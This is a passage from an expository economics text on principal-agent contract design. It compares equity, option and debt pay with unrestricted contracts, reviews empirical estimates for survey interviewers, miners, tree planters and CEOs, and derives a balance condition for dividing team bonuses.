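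In all these cases the principal would earn 1 if she paid nothing, so equity adds nothing to her profit. The $1/n$ guarantee therefore applies to her total profit, not to the gain from incentive pay.

The loss can be as large as the number of actions allows even with only three possible outcomes. Suppose first that revenue can only be 0 or 1,000, and each action reaches 1,000 with the probability that gives it the same average revenue as in the table. The principal still earns 1 with equity, and an unrestricted contract now does no better, because there are only two outcomes and failure brings in nothing. Now let action 4 produce revenue of 1,000.01 instead of 1,000 one time in a hundred. The principal can pay 99,630 when she sees that extra cent and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay for action 4 is again 996.3, and the principal again keeps about 3.7.

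### Options and other contracts that rise with revenue

An option fully solves the problem in the table. If the agent receives all revenue above 3.7, action 4 pays him 996.3, which just covers his cost, and no other action leaves him better off. The principal gets 3.7 without setting a separate payment for each outcome.

A threshold does not always help. Dütting and colleagues construct another setting in which every contract whose payments never fall as revenue rises, including every option, does badly. The setting adds a fifth action to the three-outcome version above. This action costs the agent 1,000 and always produces revenue of 1,000.02, so it creates almost no surplus. The unrestricted contract is unaffected because it pays nothing at 1,000.02.

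If pay may not fall as revenue rises, the agent must get at least as much at 1,000.02 as at 1,000.01. Paying 99,630 at 1,000.01 would then lead him to take the fifth action, which costs him only 3.7 more than the fourth and earns him at least that payment every time. To prevent this, the principal must keep the payment at 1,000.01 within about 3.7 of the payment at 1,000. She then pays almost entirely for revenue of 1,000, which less costly actions also produce some of the time, so her profit falls back to about 1. In settings like this one, the ratio between the best unrestricted profit and the best profit from a rising contract can approach $n-1$.

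All of these settings satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property that Innes assumes. The result for rising contracts still seems less worrying than the result for equity, because a principal could hardly use the unrestricted contract that rising contracts fail to match. That contract pays a very large sum for one extra cent and nothing for two, so an agent who produced two extra cents could collect the sum by hiding one.

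### When the agent's ability is uncertain

The worst case for equity also depends on exact numbers. The next table keeps the four actions with certain revenue but changes all the agent's costs by the same percentage.

| Agent's costs | Best equity profit | Best unrestricted profit | Loss from equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 100.9 | 103.3 | 2% |
| 1% lower | 10.99 | 13.66 | 20% |
| As in the original table | 1 | 3.70 | 73% |
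| 1% higher | 1 | 1.83 | 45% |
| 10% higher | 1 | 1.09 | 8% |

Action 4 has a surplus of only 3.7 on revenue of 1,000. A slightly less able agent cannot do it profitably, and a slightly more able one creates a surplus that the principal can capture quite well by paying the agent a share of revenue. A principal who is unsure of the agent's ability has to average over such cases.

Alon, Dütting and colleagues study this kind of uncertainty in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2023). In their model, each action takes a known number of units of effort, $e_i$, and the agent has a private cost $c$ per unit. The principal knows only how likely each cost is. She may offer a menu of contracts for the agent to choose from. The model's linear contract is a single pure share, which is equity.

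With a share $\theta$, the agent's payoff from action $i$ is

$$\theta R_i-c\,e_i=\theta\Big(R_i-\frac{c}{\theta}\,e_i\Big).$$

An agent with unit cost $c$ and a share $\theta$ of the revenue chooses the same action as an agent who owns all the revenue but has a unit cost of $c/\theta$. With a half share, he acts like an owner whose costs are twice as high. The principal can get a good part of the first-best surplus by offering a share to the lower-cost agents if agents with much higher costs would still create a good part of that surplus, but not if only agents with almost exactly the lowest cost can create any.

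Alon and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let $c_q$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of agents do not exceed, and suppose that agents with costs above $c_q/\theta$ account for at least a fraction $\eta$ of the first-best surplus. Then equity with the share $\theta$ earns at least $(1-\theta)\,\eta\,q$ of that surplus, however many actions there are. They get better figures for particular distributions:

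- If costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, some equity share earns at least half of the best possible profit.
- If costs are evenly spread from zero up to a level at which the principal would not want to hire the agent, a half share is exactly optimal.
- If costs follow a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a standard deviation at least 1.77 times the mean, equity earns at least a third of the best profit.

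A guarantee of a third or a half looks weak, and Alon and colleagues warn against taking the constants literally. They stress that the guarantee no longer gets worse as the number of actions grows. But the guarantee holds only for some kinds of uncertainty. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100 but only agents with costs just above 1 can do anything worthwhile, the principal in effect knows whom she is hiring, and the loss can again be proportional to the number of actions. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti also found in 2021 that when agents have private information about both their costs and how their actions affect revenue, the loss can grow with the number of types of agent, even if each has only two actions.

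The guarantee for equity does not extend to debt contracts, in which the agent keeps all revenue above a threshold $K$. Suppose the agent can choose a job with any revenue up to 2,000, and that a job with revenue $r$ takes $r^2/4$ units of effort. His cost $c$ per unit of effort is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If he keeps half the revenue, he picks a job that brings in $1/c$, or 2,000 if that is smaller, and the principal earns 4.30 on average. Alon and colleagues' upper bound on what any menu of contracts could earn is 4.55.

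With debt, the agent picks the job with the largest surplus and accepts the contract only if that surplus is at least $K$. The surplus is $1/c$ except for the very ablest agents. For any $K$ between 1 and 1,000, the principal collects $K$ with probability $1/K$, so she earns 1 on average. Other values of $K$ earn her less. With debt, she collects the same amount from every agent who accepts, while with equity she collects more from an abler agent because he brings in more revenue. As the largest job grows, the equity profit rises without limit and the debt profit stays at 1.

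Gottlieb and Moreira's conditions under which a single debt contract is optimal do not contradict this. As Alon and colleagues point out, those conditions require that an idle agent still bring in some revenue, which is not the case in their model.

### Options when output follows a gamma distribution

Bose and colleagues study the kind of case economists usually model, in which a principal hires one risk-averse agent with no wealth. Each unit of output is worth 1 to her. Output follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers, with mean $pa$, where $a$ is the agent's effort and $p$ is its productivity. When $p$ is 1, output has the same exponential distribution as the running time in Holmström's repairman example. When $p$ is large, the distribution looks like a bell curve. The agent's utility from pay $w$ is $2w^b$, with $b$ at most 1/2, and effort costs him $a^d$,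 with $d$ at least 1.

In their benchmark, $p$ is 4, the agent has square-root utility and a quadratic cost of effort, and his outside offer is worth nothing to him. Their best "linear" contract there is an option, and it costs the principal only about 1% of the profit she would earn with the unrestricted contract. The unrestricted contract starts paying at an output of 2.875 and curves upwards, while the option starts paying at a higher output and rises in a straight line. They differ most at very high outputs, but output exceeds 12 less than 1.5% of the time. Over the outputs that usually occur, the two contracts give the agent similar incentives, and his effort is 1.24 with the option and 1.26 with the unrestricted contract.

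Bose and colleagues then vary productivity, risk aversion, the cost of effort and the agent's outside offer. In their 2007 draft, the best linear contract always earns at least 90% of the unrestricted profit when $p$ is at least 1, 94% when $p$ is at least 4, and 97% when $p$ is at least 10. When $p$ is 0.1, the guarantee falls to 82%. In the version published in 2011, the guarantee is 95%, provided that the productivity of effort is "not too meager".

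The draft's figures come from a numerical search over many combinations of values, so they describe this family of cases and do not prove a bound for all contracts. The largest loss for $p$ of at least 1 is 9.98%. It occurs when the agent's outside offer is so good that the principal's profit is only a tenth of the agent's reservation utility, the lowest ratio the study allows.

Productivity matters because the threshold motivates the agent by threatening him with no pay for low output. When $p$ is low, even a hard-working agent often produces almost nothing, so the threat mostly punishes bad luck. When $p$ is high, very low output is unlikely unless he has shirked, so the principal can set a high threshold without exposing a hard worker to much risk.

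### Pure shares of the same output

An option does well in this model mainly because of its threshold. If the threshold must be zero, the principal's profit in the benchmark falls to 1.85, or 49% of the unrestricted profit. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2009) study this case in *On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts*. A piece rate pays a fixed amount per unit of output, so it is the same as equity in their model.

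The best piece rate has a simple formula. With a share $\theta$, the agent's best effort is proportional to $\theta^{\,b/(d-b)}$, and the principal's profit is $(1-\theta)\,p\,a$. A larger share raises effort but leaves her with less of the output. The two effects balance at

$$\theta=\frac{b}{d},$$

as long as the agent would accept that share. With square-root utility and a quadratic cost of effort, the best share is one quarter. It does not depend on $p$, whereas an option's threshold does. The next table combines the results of the two studies for this agent when his outside offer is worth nothing.

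| Productivity $p$ | Unrestricted profit | Earned by the best option | Earned by the best equity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 98% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.427 | 98% | 64% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 99% | 56% |
| 4 | 3.77 | 99% | 49% |
| 10 | 14.44 | 99% | 44% |
| 50 | 134.65 | 99.9% | 41% |

The option does slightly better as productivity rises, and equity does much worse. The standard deviation of output is $1/\sqrt{p}$ times its mean, so it equals the mean when $p$ is 1 but is only 14% of the mean when $p$ is 50. At $p = 50$, output is therefore a fairly accurate measure of how hard the agent has worked. The best option uses this by paying nothing for the first 129 units, when expected output is about 179. Equity gives the agent a quarter of those units too, although he would have produced many of them even if he had shirked. He works only 41% as much under equity as under the unrestricted contract.

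We can calculate the limit of the last column. If output revealed effort exactly, the principal could pay the agent just enough to cover the first-best effort and would earn $\tfrac34 p^{4/3}$. If she gave the agent a quarter share instead, she would earn just under 40% of that (a fraction $16^{-1/3}$). So in this family equity never does as badly as in the worst case, even when productivity is very high.

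Other changes can lower equity's share of the unrestricted profit. With $p$ at 2, equity earns 33% of that profit if the cost of effort is proportional to effort. It earns 95% if $d$ is 20, because the agent then works about equally hard under either contract. It earns 38% if the utility exponent $b$ is 0.1 and 11% if $b$ is 0.01. When $b$ is this low, money makes little difference to the agent unless his pay is close to zero. Under the unrestricted contract the principal can threaten him with no pay, but equity always pays him something.

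In the three-outcome example, equity did almost as well as the unrestricted contract when the agent had square-root utility. Both outcomes that brought in revenue in that example became more likely with effort. With gamma-distributed output, the likelihood ratio at output $x$ is $(x-pa)/a^2$, which is negative for every output below the mean, $pa$. Equity pays the agent for those outputs too, which weakens his incentive to work.

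A better outside offer makes equity more attractive relative to the unrestricted contract, up to a point. When $p = 2$, a quarter share gives the agent a utility of about 0.69 after his cost of effort, while the unrestricted contract gives him only what he needs to accept the job. Raising his reservation utility from 0 to 0.6 therefore leaves the principal's equity profit at 0.72 but cuts her unrestricted profit from 1.29 to 1.01. At a reservation utility of 1.4, the best share is 72% and equity earns 98% of the unrestricted profit. Equity's payments at low outputs are no longer wasted, because the principal now has to pay the agent that money in some form. If the outside offer improves much further, she must give him nearly all the output, and her equity profit disappears.

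### Why the two approaches give such different answers

Part of the difference arises because "linear" can describe a contract with or without a threshold. The 90% and 95% guarantees allow a threshold, which also removes the loss in the four-action table. The worst-case limit of $1/n$ applies to a pure share, so the figures for piece rates are the relevant comparison. Those figures are much worse than the guarantees for options but still far from the worst case.

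Dütting and colleagues observe that a pure share can be far from optimal only if the agent has many actions and both expected revenues and costs vary enormously. They think few popular models have all three features. A model in which the agent can choose any amount of effort from zero upwards does have all three, but equity may still do reasonably well in it. Suppose a risk-neutral agent's effort $a$ costs him $a^d$, with $d > 1$, and brings in expected revenue proportional to $a$. The best share is $1/d$, which earns the principal a fraction $d^{-1/(d-1)}$ of the first-best surplus. That fraction is half when the cost is quadratic, and it never falls below $1/e$, or about 37%.

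The shape of the cost curve explains this. When cost is a power of effort, most of the surplus comes from effort near the first-best level, so one share can secure a good part of it. In the four-action table, by contrast, raising revenue from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.9 to the surplus each time. To get each of these gains with equity, the principal must give up nine tenths of the share of revenue she still has.

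## What losses have been estimated from real pay schemes?

Equity can cost a principal anywhere from a few per cent of her profit to most of it, depending on how the cost of effort rises and how closely output tracks effort. Theorists make assumptions about both, but researchers with pay records can estimate them by finding the cost of effort that best explains what workers produced under the pay they received. They can then calculate what the employer would have earned with the best contract the model allows. They cannot see effort, and often do not know what the output is worth to the employer, so every estimate relies on assumptions about what they cannot observe.

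### French survey interviewers

D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, studied interviewers for Insee, the French national statistics institute, which paid them about 4.7 euros for each household on their list and a bonus for each completed interview. For its survey of living conditions, Insee raised the bonus from 20.2 euros in 2002 to 22.9 in 2003. Among households where a family lived, the response rate rose from 79.8% to 83.1%.

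D’Haultfœuille and Février use the increase in the bonus to estimate how the cost of effort rises. Interviewers keep trying to reach households until the cost of a slightly higher response rate equals the bonus. Suppose the median interviewer reached 80% of households at the old bonus and 83% at the new one. Because the new bonus was 13% higher, marginal cost must be 13% higher at 83% than at 80%. If another interviewer reached 83% at the old bonus and 86% at the new one, marginal cost at 86% is 13% higher again. Repeating this step gives a series of points on the cost curve, without any assumption about its shape. They then fit a smooth curve through the points, and this curve rises steeply as the response rate approaches 100%.

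The method would fail if families had been harder to reach in 2003 or if Insee had given interviewers different areas. But housing characteristics barely changed, and Insee did not change the bonus on its other regular surveys that October. A test also showed no sign that the higher bonus had attracted better interviewers.

Insee does not sell its interviews, so the researchers inferred what an interview is worth to it by assuming that it had chosen the best bonus possible under a simple contract. Raising the bonus by one euro costs Insee a euro on each interview it would have got anyway, or 0.83 euros per household. It also brings in extra interviews, and Insee gains the value of each one minus the bonus. At the best bonus the cost and the gain are equal, which implies that an interview was worth 110.8 euros in 2003. The bonus was about 21% of that value, and the contract was a fixed share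 of the value plus a small constant.

The unrestricted contract in this setting pays a separate amount for every possible number of completed interviews. It would have raised the response rate from 83% to 93% and Insee's expected surplus from 68.3 to 80.9 euros per household. The simple contract therefore cost Insee about 16% of what it could have earned. As a fraction of the gain from incentives, the loss is almost as large, about 15%, because the model's interviewers would make no effort without a bonus. The calculation sets no lower limit on what an interviewer can receive for one interview or more, so ruling out negative payments could only reduce the loss.

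If Insee had known each interviewer's ability and effort, its surplus would have been 103.0 euros, so hidden information costs it 22% even with the best contract. Almost all of that loss comes from hidden differences in ability. Hidden effort costs Insee less than 0.01% of its surplus, because the model's interviewers are risk-neutral and their results on several households reveal their effort well enough on average. Risk neutrality is a reasonable assumption here because Insee paid the average interviewer only about 360 euros for the families in the 2003 survey, and the job was usually not the household's main income.

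A single bonus for everyone overpays the most able interviewers, and the unrestricted contract recovers part of the excess. Only 4.2% of interviewers, the least efficient, would have gained from switching to it. Adjusting a simple bonus for experience and area, which Insee could observe, would have raised the surplus by just 0.15%, with bonuses ranging from 20.2 to 25.5 euros.

The value of an interview is the least reliable part of the calculation. If Insee set the bonus out of habit or to fit a budget, the inferred value and the surpluses are wrong. D'Haultfœuille and Février acknowledge that a budget limit could have affected the 2003 bonus, but they find very similar results for 2001 and 2002, when the bonus was lower and such a limit is unlikely to have mattered.

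### Bonuses in a copper mine

A copper mine that paid production bonuses to teams of workers seems to have lost much more. Ferrall and Shearer (1999), in *Incentives and Transactions Costs Within the Firm*, fitted a model of risk-averse miners to the mine's payroll records and compared profit under the bonus with profit under full information. Hidden information accounted for half of the shortfall, and the other half arose because the bonus provided incentives and insurance less well than the best contract would have.

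D'Haultfœuille and Février report that incomplete information cost the mine 33% of full-information profit and that the simple bonus cost it about 50%. These figures match an equal split of the shortfall between the two causes if the 50% is a fraction of what the best contract would have earned. With full-information profit set at 100, the best contract earns 67 and the bonus about 34, so each step loses about 33. The next table puts the French figures on the same scale.

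| | French interviewers | Copper miners |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 100 | 100 |
| Best contract with hidden information | 78 | 67 |
| Simple contract in use | 66 | about 34 |
| Loss from the simple form, as a share of the best contract's profit | 16% | about 50% |

An earlier version of the mine study, *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* (Ferrall and Shearer, 1994), gave a lower estimate, attributing only a third of the shortfall to the form of the bonus. If hidden information had cost the same 33 points then, the simple form would have cost the mine 25% of the best contract's profit instead of 50%. The 1994 paper attributes the information cost to weak incentives and free-riding within teams, while the 1999 paper divides it about equally between incentives and insurance for the miners. It is unclear whether this difference in accounting changed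 the estimate.

This sensitivity is expected because Ferrall and Shearer estimate the loss using the restrictions that their agency model places on the miners' pay. If the model is wrong about the miners' risk aversion or how they respond to their teammates, the error passes directly into the estimated loss. The French estimate also depends on a model, but its cost curve comes from an actual change in the bonus.

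### Tree planters in British Columbia

Tree-planting firms in British Columbia typically receive a fixed price per tree from a timber company or the government and pay the planter a fixed amount per tree, which is equity pay.

A tree-planting firm's ordinary records give a misleading picture of how pay affects output. In *The Response to Incentives and Contractual Efficiency*, Paarsch and Shearer (2007) found that a 1% higher rate per tree went with about 2% fewer trees planted. The firm pays more on steep or rocky ground, where planting is slow, so a high rate is a sign of difficult terrain.

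The researchers therefore persuaded a firm to run an experiment in 2003. The firm divided each of three areas of land in two and paid the usual rate on one half and up to 20% more on the other. With the terrain held constant, a 1% higher rate raised output by about 0.4%. The researchers used this response to estimate each planter's cost of effort without assuming that the firm maximised its profit, so they could test whether it did.

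Estimates from an experiment with planters imply that adding the same base wage for everyone, and adjusting the rate to match, would have had a negligible effect on profit. A separate base wage for each planter would have raised profit by about 14% while leaving every planter as well off as before. If the firm had also captured what planters earned above their outside offers, the gain would have been about 45%. Equity therefore cost the firm little compared with other linear contracts that treat everyone alike, but a good deal compared with linear contracts tailored to each planter. The experiment does not measure what a curved pay schedule would have added.

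An earlier study of the same industry, Paarsch and Shearer's *On the Elasticity of Effort for Piece Rates* (1997), estimated a much larger response to pay. They used the 1994 payroll of a firm with 155 planters to estimate that a 1% higher piece rate raises effort by 2.2%. They calculated that the firm could have raised its profit by at least 17% by selling the project to the agent, which here means charging planters a fee to work and then paying them the full price of each tree.

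Paarsch and Shearer made their 1997 estimate without an experiment, so they had to assume how much planters could earn elsewhere. The 2003 experiment suggests that the amount they assumed was too low, and they concluded that this had distorted the estimate.

The loss from equity depends heavily on the size of the response. In the model with a power cost of effort and a risk-neutral agent, the best equity share earns the principal 44% of the first-best surplus if the response is 2.2, and 62% if it is 0.37, the figure from the experimental model. Neither number applies directly to the planters, who have other job offers, but the same output data could support either one, depending on what the researcher assumes about those offers.

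In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, Shearer compares piece rates with fixed wages in a tree-planting experiment. He estimates that switching to fixed wages would raise the cost of planting a tree by only 2.7%, assuming that the firm pays enough to make planters value the job and work as hard as they did on fixed wages in the experiment. Workers on a fixed wage may work reasonably hard to keep their jobs, so incentive pay may add less than it does in the simplest models, where an agent on a fixed wage makes no effort.

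### The pay of chief executives

Dittmann and Maug (2007), in *Lower Salaries and No Options?*, estimated how much shareholders could save by changing a chief executive's contract, without having to measure his disutility of effort, which no one observes. In their model, the contract influences a CEO's effort only through the extra utility he expects when the company's value rises, which can be calculated from his existing shares and options. They assumed that shareholders already get the effort they want and looked for the cheapest contract that gives the CEO the same incentive and the same expected utility. They did this for 598 American CEOs, using pay data for 1999 and 2000. Letting shareholders choose a different level of effort could only increase the saving.

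The calculation depends on the CEO's wealth outside the company, estimated from his past income, and on his aversion to risk. In the central case, his relative risk aversion is 3, which is within the range that researchers on executive pay consider reasonable. Share prices are assumed to follow a lognormal distribution.

In one example, a company can give a CEO the same incentive with a share worth $100 or with options worth $95. He cannot sell either one or spread the risk, so he values the share at $40 and the options at $25. If his salary is fixed, the options save the company $5. If the company can cut his salary by the value he places on the new pay, the share costs it a net $60 and the options a net $70, so it should use shares.

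Dittmann and Maug find that the second situation is typical when salaries can adjust. At a risk aversion of 3, only 1.3% of the CEOs should have any options. On average, the CEOs should hold more shares (2.75% of the company instead of 2.29%) and receive lower salaries. Almost half should receive no salary and invest some of their own savings in the company. This would cut the expected cost of the CEOs' pay by 19.6% on average.

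That saving comes from choosing a better mix of salary, shares and options. It does not measure the cost of restricting contracts to a simple form, because for nearly all CEOs the best mix is itself a linear contract with a constant, which may be negative. To measure that cost, we have to compare simple contracts with ones that can be nonlinear. The next table sets the cost of actual pay at 100. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are ratios of average costs.

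| Contract | Average saving | Expected cost of pay | Cost above the unrestricted contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | – | 100 | 82% |
| Best salary, shares and options | 19.6% | 80.4 | 47% |
| The same, but the CEO may owe options to the company | 36.5% | 63.5 | 16% |
| Shares and two kinds of option, which he may owe | 39.0% | 61.0 | 11% |
| Unrestricted | 45.2% | 54.8 | – |

The best ordinary contract costs shareholders almost half as much again as the unrestricted one. When a CEO owes options to the company, he gives up part of the gain above a certain share price. His pay then rises quickly at low prices and slowly at high ones. Holmström's condition explains why this is attractive. With lognormal prices, it requires the share price $P$ and the CEO's final wealth $W$ to satisfy

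$$W^{\rho}=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\ln P,$$

where $\rho$ is his relative risk aversion and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. At a risk aversion of 3, wealth is the cube root of a line in $\ln P$, which is very flat at ordinary prices. If the share price ends one standard deviation above its expected level, the CEO's wealth rises by 5.9%, compared with 107.4% under his actual contract.

The unrestricted contract provides most of its incentive through ruinous penalties at very low share prices. Its formula applies only above a cut-off, which averages between 0.5% and 4.2% of the current share price for moderate risk aversion. Below the cut-off the CEO loses nearly everything, much as in the scheme that Mirrlees analysed. The incentive depends on the probability of disasters, which are almost absent from a sample of firms still in business, so the 45.2% saving depends heavily on the assumed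 distribution.

Such a contract would also make a CEO very cautious. A rise of one percentage point in share price volatility would lower his utility by 18.4%, compared with 2.5% under actual pay. Dittmann and Maug therefore regard the best combination of salary and shares as the most realistic alternative to what companies do. Switching to it would save shareholders $12.3 million per CEO on average, but only 0.34% of the company's value.

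### Why later calibrations find smaller savings

If the model is right, almost every board gives its CEO a poorly designed contract. Dittmann and Maug consider this possible, since CEOs with influence over their boards may use options to enrich themselves. They also show that the model can reproduce the contracts seen in practice if salaries cannot fall, but they find little support for that explanation.

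Other economists have instead changed the model to include the CEO's incentives to take risks. A CEO with a lot of shares has much to lose from a risky project, even one that shareholders want. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* (*Review of Finance*) explains that options reward him for taking risks, but he values them less than shares because they lose all their value in a downturn, just when the rest of his portfolio is doing badly. When the calibration includes risk-taking incentives, the best contract has many options and little or no stock. The options have strike prices below the current share price, so they keep some value after a moderate fall. Switching from actual pay to this contract saves an average of only 5.3% of pay costs, about a quarter of the original estimate.

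The model also comes closer to practice if it assumes that a CEO minds a loss more than he enjoys an equal gain. The cheapest contracts then combine stock and options in roughly the proportions that companies use.

These changes reduce the estimated waste because the model now includes a reason for paying options, but they do not show that companies pay options for that reason. A researcher who starts from the pay that companies choose and adds motives until the model fits will find small losses, whether boards choose well or badly. The French study's assumption that Insee picked its best simple bonus has a similar effect. The tree-planting experiment avoids this by estimating the planters' costs without assuming anything about how well the firm maximises profit.

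### Contracts that survive long enough to study

The simple pay schemes that researchers can study are probably the ones where simplicity costs employers least, because a scheme must operate for long enough to leave good records. Insee, for example, paid its interviewers in much the same way until 2013. An employer who loses half her profit to a badly shaped contract has a strong reason to replace it, and if she doesn't, a competitor may drive her out of business. Bose and colleagues' calculations suggest that equity would cost more in jobs where output tracks effort closely.

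The selection is not perfect, since the copper mine apparently kept a bonus that cost it half of the attainable profit. Ferrall and Shearer attribute this to the cost of running a more complicated scheme. If they are right, the mine's owners gave up nothing by keeping the simple bonus, because a better scheme would have cost at least as much to run as it gained. We cannot tell from the payroll records whether this explanation is right or the owners made a mistake, because either would produce the same bonus and the same gap below the profit from the model's best contract.

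## How is incentive pay divided within a team when pay can vary by outcome?

When a bonus depends on what a whole team produces, the principal has to decide both which outcomes to reward and how to divide the bonus. Paying one member more makes him work harder, which can change how hard his colleagues want to work. Dasaratha and colleagues work out the best unrestricted contract. Their model is the same as for a single agent, except that team performance $Y$ now depends on everyone's effort and $\tau_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s payment in outcome $s$.

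### Two agents who help each other

Suppose that an engineer and an assistant work on a project that earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success, in per cent, equals team performance:

$$Y=10a_1+5a_2+a_1a_2,$$

where $a_1$ is the engineer's effort and $a_2$ the assistant's. Both are risk-neutral, and effort $a$ costs either of them $a^2/2$. The numbers 10 and 5 are their standalone productivities, or what a unit of effort adds when the colleague does nothing. Because of the last term, each agent's effort is worth more when the other works harder.

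The principal promises the engineer and the assistant 25 each if the project succeeds. One more point of performance raises the chance of success by 0.01, so each agent's marginal reward for performance is 0.25. The engineer works until his marginal cost, $a_1$, equals $0.25(10+a_2)$, and the assistant works until $a_2$ equals $0.25(5+a_1)$, so their efforts are 3 and 2. The project succeeds 46% of the time, and the principal's expected profit is 23.

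An agent's **marginal productivity**, $\alpha_i$, is the performance that one more unit of his effort adds while everyone else's effort stays the same. Here it is 12 for the engineer and 8 for the assistant.

When the engineer works harder, his colleagues' effort also changes. If the principal motivates him to work one unit harder, performance rises by 12 directly. The assistant's effort becomes more valuable by 1 per unit, so he works 0.25 units more, which adds another 2. The engineer then works a further sixteenth of a unit, and each round of responses is a sixteenth the size of the one before. Performance rises by $14/(1-\tfrac{1}{16})$, or 14.9, in total. This is the engineer's **centrality**, the total effect on team performance of strengthening his incentive. The same calculation gives 11.7 for the assistant.

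For a team of any size, let $G_{ij}$ be the amount by which a unit of agent $j$'s effort raises agent $i$'s marginal productivity, and let $M_i=\sum_s P_s'(Y)\,u_i(\tau_i(s))$ be agent $i$'s marginal reward. The **spillover matrix** has the entries

$$S_{ij}=\frac{M_i\,G_{ij}}{C_i''(a_i)}.$$

Each entry is the extra effort that agent $i$ makes when agent $j$ works one unit harder. The curvature of his cost, $C_i''$, appears because an agent whose marginal cost rises steeply responds less. Adding up all the rounds of responses gives the centralities:

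$$c^{\top}=\alpha^{\top}\left(I+S+S^2+\cdots\right)=\alpha^{\top}(I-S)^{-1}.$$

If the agents' efforts are substitutes, the entries between them are negative. Colleagues then work less when one agent works harder, and his centrality can be lower than his productivity.

### The balance condition

Equal bonuses are a mistake in the example. Paying the engineer one more unit raises his marginal reward by 0.01 and his effort by 0.12 before anyone else responds, so performance rises by $0.12\times14.9$, or about 1.8 points. Paying the assistant the same amount adds only 0.9 points.

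Giving the engineer the whole 50 is also a mistake, because the assistant then has no reason to work and won't respond to the engineer's effort. But if the assistant did a little work, an engineer with a marginal reward of 0.5 would respond strongly.

| Pay on success (engineer, assistant) | Efforts | Productivity $\alpha$ | Centrality $c$ | $\alpha\times c$ | Chance of success | Principal's profit |
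|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25 | 3.0, 2.0 | 12.0, 8.0 | 14.9, 11.7 | 179, 94 | 46% | 23.0 |
| 50, 0 | 5.0, 0 | 10.0, 10.0 | 10.0, 15.0 | 100, 150 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 43.7, 15.6 | 5.1, 1.6 | 11.6, 10.1 | 14.1, 16.2 | 163, 163 | 66% | 27.0 |

The last row shows the best contract. The engineer is more productive and the assistant more central, and the two products are equal. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind holds at every optimal contract. Each outcome $s$ has a number $\lambda_s$ such that, for every agent who receives money in that outcome,

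$$\lambda_s=\frac{\alpha_i\,c_i\,u_i'(\tau_i(s))}{C_i''(a_i)}.$$

Productivity times centrality times responsiveness to money is therefore equal for all these agents. Responsiveness is the ratio $u_i'/C_i''$, which is high if an extra unit of money matters to agent $i$ and his marginal cost of effort rises slowly. An earlier March 2026 draft by Dasaratha and colleagues describes responsiveness as the marginal utility of money alone, which gives the same comparison only if all the agents' cost functions have the same curvature.

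To prove the condition, suppose the principal raises agent $i$'s payment in outcome $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. His marginal reward rises by $P_s'u_i'\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $\alpha_i$ and dividing by $C_i''$ gives his direct change in effort, and multiplying by $c_i$ turns that into a change in performance:

$$\Delta Y=l\,P_s'(Y)\;\alpha_i c_i\,\frac{u_i'(\tau_i(s))}{C_i''(a_i)}\;\varepsilon.$$

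The factor $l$ accounts for feedback from performance to incentives. When performance changes, the rates $P_s'$ may change too, which changes every agent's marginal reward and therefore performance again. This feedback has the same proportional effect regardless of whose pay caused the initial change, because agents influence the outcome only through $Y$.

The principal can now take $\varepsilon$ from agent $j$ in outcome $s$ and give it to agent $i$. Her total payment in every outcome stays the same, so her profit changes only if performance does. If the two agents' products differ, moving money one way raises performance and moving it the other way lowers it. At an optimal contract, a small change in performance must affect her profit, because otherwise she would not pay to influence it. One of the two shifts would therefore increase her profit, so the contract could not have been optimal.

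The cheapest way to reach a given level of performance satisfies the balance condition, even if the principal has chosen the wrong level. But the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a contract that satisfies it may still be a poor one.

### Ranking agents and outcomes

The balance condition fixes the ratio of two agents' marginal utilities at the same value in every outcome where both are paid. If they have the same strictly concave utility function, the agent with the lower marginal utility has more money. So if the engineer earns more than the assistant in one outcome, he earns at least as much in every outcome. The assistant cannot be paid in an outcome where the engineer gets nothing, because the first unit of pay would motivate the engineer more than the last unit motivates the assistant.

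How agents rank in incentive pay depends on each agent's productivity times centrality, divided by the curvature of the agent's cost. This ranking holds only if the agents value money in the same way. Otherwise, a risk-averse agent might get more than a risk-neutral colleague after a moderate success and less after a great one.

The common value $\lambda_s$ is proportional to $P_s/P_s'$, the price of incentives at outcome $s$, so the principal faces the same price for every agent. Each agent's pay therefore follows Holmström's rule for a single agent, with higher pay in outcomes that have a higher likelihood ratio.

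If team performance is 0.2 in the earlier project with revenues of 0, 10 and 20, the likelihood ratios at 10 and 20 are 1.43 and 2.73. For agents with square-root utility, pay is proportional to the square of the likelihood ratio, so every member of the team earns 3.6 times as much at 20 as at 10. If the engineer's ranking index is twice the assistant's, he earns four times as much in both outcomes. For example, the assistant might get 0.5 and 1.8, and the engineer 2 and 7.3. In effect, the principal sets a bonus pool that depends on revenue and divides it in fixed proportions. The fixed proportions depend on square-root utility. If the agents had the same constant absolute risk aversion, the engineer would instead earn a fixed sum more than the assistant in every outcome where both were paid.

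If the agents are risk-neutral, the team shares one bonus, paid only when revenue is 20. A single risk-neutral agent would also receive all his pay at that outcome.

### Productive agents and collaborative agents

Productivity and centrality both depend on the contract, so the balance condition does not say in advance who should earn more. To find out, Dasaratha and colleagues study a project that can only succeed or fail, with quadratic costs and a team whose members differ in two fixed traits. Agent $i$ has a standalone productivity $k_i$ and a complementarity $\beta_i$, which measures how strongly his effort combines with other people's:

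$$Y=\sum_i k_i a_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \beta_i a_i\Big)^2.$$

The number $\rho$ sets the overall strength of the complementarities. In this case the balance condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{u_i'(\tau_i)}\;\propto\;k_i^2+B_1k_i\beta_i+B_2\beta_i^2,$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same for every agent and depend on the strength of the spillovers. The natural measure of that strength is the spectral radius $\mu$ of the spillover matrix, which here is the size of each round of responses relative to the one before. In equilibrium it is always below 1.

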